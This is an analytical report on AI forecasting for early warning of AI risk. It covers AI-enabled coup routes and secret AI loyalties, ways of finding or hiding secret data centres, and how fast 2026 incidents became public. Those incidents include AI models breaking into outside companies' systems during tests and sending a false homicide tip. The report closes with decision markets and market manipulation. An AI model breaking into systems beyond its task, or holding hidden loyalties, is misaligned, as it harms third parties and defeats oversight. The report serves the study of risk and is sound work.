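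On events in 2027–28, which cannot have happened yet, the AI forecasters mostly agreed with the crowd. The correlation between the median AI forecast and Metaculus was 0.88, but 0.65 without events that had already happened in 2025–26. FutureSearch gave the events an average probability of 42%, Mantic 34% and Preseen 31%. The AI systems differed partly because they took base rates from different periods. A forecaster that takes its base rate for prosecuting opponents from the decades after Watergate will give a much lower figure than one that starts in 2025. The forecasts were also made at different times. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August.

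All of these events leave a public trace, such as a court filing or a pardon. The index is therefore better suited to detecting slow erosion than a seizure of power that a few people prepare in private.

### Signs of an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities a coup needs. Each suggests signs a forecaster could look for, but some of these signs are much easier to see than others.

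| Route | What the public could see | What only insiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders | Military and civil service budgets, contracts, staff cuts, rules on who commands autonomous weapons | The instructions and training that determine whom the systems obey |
| Secret loyalties | Almost nothing, unless an independent audit finds them | Changes to training data, and who made them |
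| Exclusive access to coup-enabling capabilities | Who owns the chips, how long companies go without releasing a model | How strong the unreleased models are and who may use them |

A large AI workforce is the easiest of these to watch for, because replacing soldiers and clerks takes money and usually a change of rules. A forecaster could estimate the chance that a government will deploy armed systems that carry out orders with no person in the chain of command who could refuse. In most democracies the answer is public, though secret budgets would hide part of it.

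Secret loyalties are at the other extreme. Suppose only one in twenty AI systems with a secret loyalty ever shows an outward sign of it. If the chance of such a loyalty was 1% before anyone looked, it is still 0.95% after a search of public sources finds nothing. Officials should not be reassured when a forecaster fails to find evidence it was unlikely to find. Forecasting whether a developer will let independent auditors test for secret loyalties is more useful, because outsiders can see a refusal.

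Davidson and colleagues consider concentration of AI capabilities both between projects and within the leading ones. Outsiders can follow concentration between projects fairly well by counting chips and comparing released models, but they know much less about concentration within a project. OpenAI at least announced what its unreleased model had done on the Navier-Stokes problem, but a group planning a coup would have no reason to announce its results. Insiders may give a plan away by betting on it in a prediction market, but outsiders can't tell whether the price moved for that reason or because somebody manipulated it.

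### Secret AI projects

A secret AI project is easier to find than a plot because it needs things that are hard to hide. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, a building, cooling equipment and skilled staff.

Size matters most. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well outsiders could find undeclared data centres of different sizes. They measured size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI:

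| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers that are far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Ordinary chillers of the kind that hospitals and supermarkets use |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers on a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that size. They conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites of 10,000 chips or more that nobody tries to hide. They think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site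 of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. The 10 MW limit comes from one analysis of open sources, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are less help on their own. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines draw power just as steadily. Like the coup forecaster above, an inspector who flagged every such site would have one real case among hundreds of innocent ones. A project could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

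The chips are easier to trace, because only a few companies make them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

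The best time to detect a hidden data centre depends on where it is built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that data centres on the seabed are technically feasible for training runs on 100,000 H100 equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Their construction would be relatively hard to hide, but once in place they would be much harder to find, although maintenance might reveal them. Builders of an underground site could disguise the digging as mining or civil works, but the finished site might be easier to detect. Forecasters should therefore ask about shipyards and cable-laying before a suspected seabed project is complete.

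Suppliers and staff can also reveal a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using the records of companies that sell data centre components, since a site needs many specialised parts besides chips. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tracking where AI researchers work, while six include satellites. AI forecasters could track researchers cheaply from public sources. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb partly because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A program could similarly look for AI researchers who stop publishing and change employers at about the same time.

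The published estimates concern the size at which a site becomes visible. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long detection would take, which matters as much for a warning. In a hypothetical example, investigators with a 5% chance of finding a secret site each month would have a 46% chance of finding it within a year, while a 15% monthly chance would give them an 86% chance. A government that expects a secret project to need a year of training would want to know which monthly rate is closer to the real one.

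The better a search is, the more a forecaster should lower the estimate when it finds nothing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a country has a secret site. If the search would have found such a site 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 0.5%. If the site would be hidden so well that the search would have found it only 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 3.6%.

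Detection will also become harder. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In about five and a half years at that rate, new chips would do the work of today's 130 MW site with under 10 MW. Better training methods would shorten that time by reducing the computing a dangerous model needs.

### When outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

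Outsiders may not know that an AI has misbehaved, even when nobody is concealing it. Most of the 2026 cases in which AI models entered outside systems happened during companies' own security tests, and outsiders heard about them only later.

| Case | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 7–8 months |
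| Earliest of three other cases at Anthropic | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic AI sends a false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |
| Spies use Claude for hacking | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | about 2 months after detection |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic itself knew about the incidents. The earliest were already three months old when it began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic had identified the three cases by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

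That review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR and announced it on 9 September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. A forecasting question about whether a company would report misaligned behaviour in a real system might have resolved no in July and yes in September, based on the same events.

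More disclosures soon followed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August an incident from its own testing of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

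Disclosures of deliberate misuse are also slow because a company may need time to investigate without alerting the attackers. Anthropic detected the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public two months later, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse, from influence operations to biological misuse, that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The oldest cases were by then about nine months old.

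An outside forecaster in June 2026 had little evidence. Suppose that no developer had reported such an intrusion in the previous 24 months. Adding one imaginary month with a report and one without gives a 1 in 26 chance of a report each month, or about 11% over the following three months. The forecaster could have raised that estimate because of Mythos's hacking ability and the intelligence agencies' warning that month. But zero was the wrong count of intrusions, since at least one Claude model had already entered real systems in January and others had followed in April.

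Knowing the number of test runs would have helped outsiders forecast the incidents. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. An outsider who knew that total and guessed that one run in 100,000 would go wrong would have expected 1.4 bad runs and put the chance of at least one at about 76%. That chance is a little too high, because runs of the same faulty test tend to fail together. Still, a company could publish how many such tests it runs, and how many of them could reach the internet, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Laws that require incident reports would also help, by shortening the time between when a company learns of an incident and when it discloses it.

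After 21 July, however, a forecaster could reasonably have given a high probability that another developer would report an intrusion within weeks, because OpenAI's rivals were running similar tests. This forecast would have been right, but it would have warned only of the announcement, because the intrusions at Anthropic had already ended.

A warning office can correct for slow reporting when it counts recent incidents. If half of all incidents become public within four months, and the office knows of three that happened four months ago, it should estimate that about six occurred. Epidemiologists make the same adjustment for late reports of disease. The correction works only for incidents that somebody eventually reports.

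To estimate the rest, the office could compare two separately compiled lists of incidents, one from the developers and one from the organisations whose systems the models entered. If the developers list ten incidents, the organisations list eight, and two are on both lists, the total is probably near 10 × 8 / 2, or 40. This assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In July 2026, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had listed its incident itself. Two cases are a very small sample, but if the overlap is that small in general, many incidents are on neither list.

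## Using conditional forecasts to choose a response

Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of a disaster caused by AI in the coming year at about 6%, and officials believe it. To choose between pausing the deployment of new AI systems, ordering inspections and doing nothing, they need to know how each option would affect the risk. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so officials could ask for the chance of disaster under each option and pick the one with the lowest chance.

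Conditional forecasts also help with warnings that change their own outcomes. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast of rising Covid infections that leads officials to impose distancing. Infections then stay low and the forecast looks wrong. A forecaster who gives one forecast of infections with distancing and another without it can be right whatever officials do.

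### How conditional markets pay out

Much of the theory of conditional forecasting comes from prediction markets. A contract on "disaster if the government pauses" might cost 14 cents. If the government pauses, the contract pays $1 if a disaster follows and nothing otherwise. If the government doesn't pause, the organisers cancel the contract and refund the 14 cents. A trader who puts the chance of disaster after a pause at 20% expects to gain 6 cents if the government pauses and loses nothing if it doesn't.

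A decision market consists of one conditional market for each possible response, and the decision maker picks the response whose price indicates the best expected outcome. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposes governing countries this way, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

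Traders can also get a conditional probability without refunds. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* describes splitting a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of two events happening or not, such as a troop movement and a war. If "pause and disaster" costs 3.3 cents and "pause" costs 24 cents, the implied chance of disaster given a pause is 3.3 / 24, or about 14%.

### Why a pause can look harmful

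Suppose the coming year is either dangerous or calm, and the government usually knows which. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Dangerous year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the government pauses deployment | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster with a pause | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster without a pause | 40% | 2% |

The pause halves the risk in both kinds of year. But the government pauses mostly when it sees danger, so a pause is a sign of danger:

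P(pause) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

P(dangerous year | pause) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

P(disaster | pause) ≈ 0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 1% ≈ 13.7%

Only about 5% of the years without a pause are dangerous, so the chance of disaster given no pause is 4%. If the government imposed a pause whatever the danger, the chance of disaster would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%, compared with 9.6% if it never paused. Pausing therefore halves the risk, but an official who compared the 13.7% chance given a pause with the 4% chance given no pause would conclude that pausing more than triples it.

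Both conditional forecasts are accurate, and a forecaster who gave them over many such years would score well. Their average, weighted by the chance of a pause, is 6.3%, which matches the overall forecast, so they would also pass a consistency check. But they give the chance of disaster given that we observe a pause, which statisticians write as P(disaster | pause). Officials need a causal forecast, the chance of disaster if somebody imposes a pause, written P(disaster | do(pause)).

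*Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection to futarchy in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight made it again ten years later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight imagines a market on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and what the order revealed about the president's mood and what else he might do.

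The same problem limits the method that Boeken and colleagues recommend. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Here the level of danger influences both. If officials read the forecasts and start pausing in half of calm years instead of a tenth, the chance of disaster given a pause falls from 13.7% to 6.4%, even though pausing is no more effective than before.

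### The reply from defenders of decision markets

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that conditional and causal forecasts can differ, but thinks good design can mostly prevent this bias. He says it arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. In the pause example, traders price the contracts before they know how dangerous the year will be, and the government decides after it finds out.

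Organisers can remove the gap by announcing when the decision will come, letting people with inside information trade, and reading the prices just before the decision. If officials have learned that the year is dangerous and have traded on it, the prices will show 20% with a pause and 40% without one. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

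An experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, tested a case that Dynomight had designed. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers would reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the markets closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the other market. Until the reveal, coin A is the better choice, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%. They were right to do so, because someone who pays 90 cents for coin B gets a dollar if it always lands heads and a refund if it always lands tails, when the organisers would flip coin A instead.

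The early price was a bad guide, as Dynomight predicted, but once everybody knew coin B's type, the prices reflected it, as Hanson's argument implies. Dynomight replies that information can also arrive at unpredictable times. The "wait" option is meant to handle that case.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, because traders know different things. Suppose a market has to decide whether to pass a bailout before a possible crisis. Approval would mean that traders collectively expect a crisis, so each trader associates the bailout with bad times and bids it down, even if it would help. A market could reject a pause on AI for the same reason. Some of Dynomight's readers partly defended these markets, arguing that a trader whose own bid pushes an option into the lead can no longer count on a refund, so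 traders should make such a bid only if they believe the option is good.

Evidence from real markets has not settled the argument. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it, and the cheaper contracts were priced much too high. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising features. Another possible explanation is that Ford cancelled some of these markets when it left a feature out of its tests. In another Manifold experiment, traders used a decision market to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a single opponent 4–3, but a player who moved at random would have won half of such matches.

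Hanson's reply is sound when the information behind a decision can reach the market. For a pause on AI, much of that information would be secret intelligence or a company's unpublished test results, and few governments would let officials use it to place bets.

Refunds also give traders little reason to correct a wrong price when a response is unlikely. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 80. If there is a 5% chance that the government will pause, the expected profit is 5% of 30 cents, or 1.5 cents. That is a 3% return on money that may be tied up for years, which is less than a savings account would pay.

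### Asking an AI forecaster for many branches

An agency could give an AI forecaster the evidence officials have, on a secure computer if necessary, and ask for the chance of disaster with and without a pause. This has the same effect as reading a market just before the decision, but needs no traders or refunds. It works only if the evidence includes everything that will sway the officials, including what they have told each other in private.

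If it is unclear how dangerous the year is, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each kind of year. In the pause example, it would give 20% and 40% for a dangerous year and 1% and 2% for a calm one. Weighting these by the chance of each kind of year, not by how often the government pauses in it, gives the correct 4.8% and 9.6%.

Usually nobody outside the government can observe the danger itself, so forecasters must use a public sign of it, such as a rise in reported incidents. The table shows the results when they compare pausing with not pausing, separately for years when the sign appears and years when it doesn't, while the government still reacts to the danger itself. A sign that is right 80% of the time appears in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones.

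| What the forecaster takes into account | Chance of disaster with a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| A public sign that is right 80% of the time | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| A public sign that is right 95% of the time | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| The danger itself | 4.8% | 9.6% |

Even with the 95% sign, a pause that halves the risk looks useless in the conditional forecasts, so a forecaster has to know nearly as much as the officials whose decision it is forecasting.

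Using several signs at once would help. Alexander reports that forecasting experts suggested combining many conditional forecasts until the response is the only thing that differs between branches. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches. That is too many for people to forecast, but at about $1 a forecast, an agency could have AI do it for roughly $1,000. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

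The variables have to describe the world before the decision. Suppose one of them is the number of AI incidents in the six months after the decision. A pause would probably reduce that number, so holding it fixed would hide part of the benefit.

Officials could also ask an AI forecaster directly what effect a response would have. A conditional market can't settle on that question, because only one of the options will ever happen. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that nobody can grade the AI's answer for the same reason. The experts he consulted were unimpressed by the idea.

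### Leaving some decisions to chance

Medical researchers test whether a drug works by giving it to randomly chosen patients. A government could do something similar by flipping a coin to decide whether to pause. The result of the flip wouldn't depend on the danger, so over many such decisions the risk would average 4.8% with a pause and 9.6% without one.

Randomness in the choice also gives experts a reason to be honest. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is really 70% can earn money only by improving the forecast for A, and earns nothing if the manager hires B. If the manager always hires the developer with the higher forecast, the expert has a reason to push B's forecast below 70% so that the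 manager hires A, the worse developer.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule prevents this in a market whose organiser always picks the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues extended the result and showed that the problem can be solved if every option keeps some chance of being chosen and the organiser divides each expert's score by that chance. If the manager would hire A only 2% of the time, a correct forecast about A earns 50 times the normal score when A is hired, so experts expect to gain as much from an honest forecast about A as from one about B. The possible payments grow without limit as the chance approaches zero. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, showed how to get the same expected payoffs by trading contracts.

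A little randomness does not help much if forecasters mix random decisions with ordinary ones. If the government makes 5% of its decisions about pausing by coin flip, the forecast given a pause falls only from 13.7% to 12.8%, and the forecast given no pause rises only from 4% to 4.2%. To get the right answer, forecasts or bets have to count only the cases that the coin decided. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* defends a design of this kind, in which a small random share of markets settles and the rest refund their traders. The design's weakness is that someone who profits from the decision can push the price at little risk, since their bets are nearly always refunded.

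In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a decision market has approved, because dropping a planned change usually costs less than making an unplanned one. In the pause example, the chance of disaster would be 27.3% in years when a random draw cancelled a planned pause and 13.7% when the pause went ahead, correctly showing that the pause halves the risk. But a government that expects danger would have to drop its main precaution because of a random draw.

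Randomising decisions about pausing would also take far too long. A government that faced two such decisions a year and left 5% of them to chance would make one random decision every ten years on average. Randomising is better suited to small measures that officials repeat many times. For example, the water regulator from earlier sections probably can't install emergency software fixes at 200 utilities at once, so it could draw lots to decide which utilities get them first and compare break-ins between the two groups until the rest receive the fixes.

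### How well AI forecasters handle conditional questions

Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. As of November 2026, the experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The institute was working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

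To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which several countries compete. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from there, so they can compare what happens with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked them about later turns. The researchers then either switched a country's government to a republic or gave the country 500 gold. For all nine models in the comparison, forecasts that took the change into account were closer on average to what happened in the altered game than forecasts that ignored it.

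In a further check, the team told Claude Opus 4.5 about a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely moved (0.165 against 0.169). With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than if it had always answered 50%. The model was therefore responding to the change and not just to the word "if". Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations and warn that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

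*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study using the same game, tested eleven models on 475 game worlds and eleven kinds of change, such as altering a country's treasury or its attitude to a rival. Ten models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but none predicted its size well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is the score for predicting no effect, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3.

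The models mostly overreacted, shifting their forecasts about as much for a meaningless change as for a real one. In the main test, 17% to 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the true size. Such errors could be expensive for a government. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, a pause that cuts its chance from 9.6% to 4.8% is worth $48 million. A forecaster that doubled the effect would value the pause at $96 million, and a government that paid $70 million for it on that basis would lose $22 million on average.

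Good ordinary forecasting did not guarantee good advice either. Li and colleagues had four models advise an AI player and compared its scores with those of a player that reviewed its own plan. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it, though Kimi had made the best ordinary forecasts of the four. The comparison covered only 36 game worlds, so it is weak evidence for preferring one adviser to another.

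GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the size of effects much better with analysis tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from 447 other games, scoring 0.13, up from −0.60 by itself. Governments have no such manual for AI policy because there have been hardly any past pauses to learn from.

*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found a similar gap outside games. Models that forecast sales accurately did not necessarily estimate the effect of a price change accurately. More data improved those estimates only when prices did not respond to demand. If a shop raises prices when demand is strong, or a government pauses when danger is high, a longer record will not separate the effect of the action from the effect of the conditions that prompted it.

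AI does better where researchers run experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models economists' preregistered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The test covered 3,068 effects from 39 papers, all with results released after the models' training data ended. The errors were small, and the ranges the models gave contained the true result about as often as they should have. This is the most encouraging evidence that AI can predict what a policy will do, but it covers only the kinds of policy that economists can test.

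### Conditional forecasts about AI policy

Officials can already buy conditional forecasts from FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page lists conditional policy forecasts as part of its work. Few published forecasts compare responses to AI risk, and no government seems to have said that it chose an AI policy because of such a forecast. The institute's conditional trees measure how strongly an event signals danger, so they don't show which response is better. In the closest example of forecasters comparing policies, two teams ranked measures against Covid under reciprocal scoring.

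An agency that wants to use conditional forecasts now could start with responses it can test. The water regulator could ask an AI forecaster how much the emergency fixes would reduce break-ins, randomly choose which utilities get them first, and score the forecast a year later. After a few dozen trials, it would know whether the forecaster tends to exaggerate, and by how much.

Nobody can run that kind of trial on a national pause, so officials should ask for the chance that the year is dangerous, and for the chance of disaster with and without a pause in both a dangerous year and a calm one. They can then challenge each number separately. In the example, the case for pausing rests mainly on the claim that a pause cuts the risk from 40% to 20% in a dangerous year. An engineer could examine that claim, but would have much less to say about the 13.7% figure alone.

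## Manipulation of prediction markets and of the forecasts that draw on them

Once officials act on forecasts, some people gain from making those forecasts wrong. An AI company that expects inspections if the estimated chance of a serious incident passes 8% would like the estimate to stay at 6%. A government that is training a model in a secret data centre wants foreign forecasters to think such a project is unlikely. Others gain from a false alarm, such as a rival of the AI company or a trader who has bet that its shares will fall. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) reports that, during the 1916 US presidential race, stories circulated that a financial agent with no party ties was manipulating the betting odds to move asset prices.

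In 2003 the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on events in the Middle East meant to give early warning, partly because of worries about manipulation. The economist Joseph Stiglitz had argued that manipulators could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm" (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*).

A false sense of security is harder to correct than a false alarm, because officials usually check an alarm but have no prompt to investigate when there isn't one.

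### Pushing a price

On some platforms, traders buy from a program called an automated market maker, which holds a reserve of Yes contracts (Y) and No contracts (N). Under the simplest pricing rule, the probability of the event is:

Price = N / (Y + N)

When someone pays x dollars for No contracts, the program turns the money into x Yes and x No contracts and adds these to its reserves. It then gives the buyer enough No contracts to bring Y × N, the product of its Yes and No reserves, back to its old value. This leaves more Yes contracts and fewer No contracts in reserve than before, so the price of Yes falls.

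Suppose a market on attacks on water utilities has reserves of 900 Yes and 100 No contracts, so the price is 10%, which is also the true chance of an attack. A company that wants to lower the price spends $806 on 853 No contracts. This changes the reserves to 1,706 Yes and 53 No, and the price falls to 3%. The company makes $47 if there is no attack and loses its $806 if there is one, so on average it loses $38.

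A trader who still believes in 10% can undo the manipulation by spending $47 on 853 Yes contracts, worth $85 on average, which returns the price to 10%. The trader's expected profit is $38, exactly what the company expects to lose. In theory, manipulation should therefore attract people who correct it. In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), manipulation can even make prices more accurate on average if traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants, because it raises the reward for finding out the truth.

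But the trader who corrects the price loses the $47 nine times in ten, and needs a reason to trust the 10% estimate over the market price. A company facing expensive regulation can easily afford $38, and can push the price again the next week.

Rasooly and Rozzi modelled traders who dislike risk and have limited money. In their basic simulation, 11 traders had estimates of the event's probability spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When the price was pushed from 50% to 55%, only about 40% of the increase faded. The price recovered further with more traders, but did not recover at all if traders based their estimates entirely on the price.

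### What happened when people tried

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) ran a laboratory market in which some traders earned extra for raising the price. These traders failed to make the price less accurate, because the others allowed for the bias and changed the prices at which they would trade. But *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) showed that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy a market's ability to gather information and mislead people who based forecasts on it.

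The evidence from markets outside the laboratory is also split:

| Market | The push | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| New York election betting, 1880–1944 | 19 public accusations that partisans had manipulated the odds | Mostly a few days |
| Iowa Electronic Market, 2000 | 11 planned trades, worth $3,116 | Half gone in two hours, all within twelve |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | Bush's price fell 13 points in 14 minutes | About 45 minutes |
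| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | Bush's price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes | A few minutes |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points up or down, in an experiment on 817 markets | Still visible after 60 days |
| Manifold, markets convertible to dollars, 2024–25 | 4 points up or down in 110 markets | Still visible after six days |

The first four rows come from Rhode and Strumpf, who studied only elections. One of them placed the Iowa trades himself, mostly late in the evening, when few people were watching. Their only evidence of manipulation in the New York markets was newspaper accusations, so they could not tell whether anyone had manipulated the odds.

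The Manifold experiments are the better test because they randomly assigned many markets to different groups. In the main one, Rasooly and Rozzi bet on Yes in about a third of the markets, bet on No in another third, and left the rest alone. The bets opened a 10-point gap between the Yes and No groups, which shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers skipped any market where the bet would have cost more than $2, based on the rate at which users could convert play money into charitable donations.

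Both sets of results fit the theory. An American presidential election has thousands of watchers and, in modern times, plenty of polls to check a price against. The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average. Within a week, Manifold prices recovered by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the others. The recovery was 47% when Metaculus carried the same question, which gave traders a second estimate, and 23% when it didn't, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.096). A market on AI risk would probably look more like Manifold's than like one on a presidential election, and many of the 817 markets were about AI.

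A failed attempt to manipulate a market price can still bring publicity. The October 2004 attack on Bush's price cost about $20,000 and got coverage in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

In autumn 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved the price on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based platform. Some people suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the likely winner. Polymarket said that a French trader was behind the accounts and that it had found no sign of manipulation. The trader claimed to be betting for profit, with the help of privately commissioned polls, and made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won. Trump's win makes that explanation more plausible, but a single election cannot show whether Polymarket's price of about 60% was more accurate than the near-even odds suggested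 by the polls. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that attempts to move the price would have longer-lasting effects in very large markets, since reversing them takes more money, but nobody has tested this.

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of market prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

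### Inside knowledge and disputed payouts

Some trades make a market's price more accurate but come from people who should not be trading. In January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Polymarket account opened weeks earlier had bet about $32,000 on contracts tied to his removal, and made more than $400,000. The following month, Israeli prosecutors charged an army reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations.

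Insiders' bets could give an early warning. If engineers at an AI company knew that a model had broken out of a test, their trades might raise the price of a contract on an AI incident weeks before the company disclosed it. But insiders want to buy cheaply, so they try not to move the price. The Maduro account paid roughly 7 or 8 cents for each contract that paid a dollar, so traders still thought the event unlikely while the account was buying.

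Betting by officials may do more harm than good. An official who has bet on a raid has a reason to hasten it, and one who has bet against a public warning has a reason to delay it. Enemies can also watch the market price for signs of a planned raid.

Other traders try to change how a question is settled. In March 2025, a holder of a large share of the tokens used to decide Polymarket's disputed questions helped settle a $7 million market on a US–Ukraine minerals deal as Yes, though the two countries had not signed one. After the Maduro raid, traders argued over whether it counted as an invasion of Venezuela, and Polymarket decided that it did not. In most Manifold markets, the user who wrote the question decides how it is settled.

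In March 2026, gamblers threatened to kill Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, because the wording of his report on an Iranian missile strike affected a Polymarket payout. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks such threats are rare and that traders more commonly exploit rules that don't match the plain meaning of the question. For AI incidents, the threats may matter more than their number suggests, because a single trade journalist may be the only public source for a break-in. Automated systems that resolve forecasting questions by searching the web would repeat whatever that journalist published.

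### US law and platform rules

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. It treats their contracts as financial derivatives and applies insider-trading law to them (Chepkova, 2026, *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*). Registered exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and must prevent price distortions (Greenberg Traurig, *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that contracts on events that one or a few people control are especially vulnerable to manipulation. Many questions about AI risk concern such events. For example, a company decides whether to report an intrusion by 30 June, and could delay its report until 1 July.

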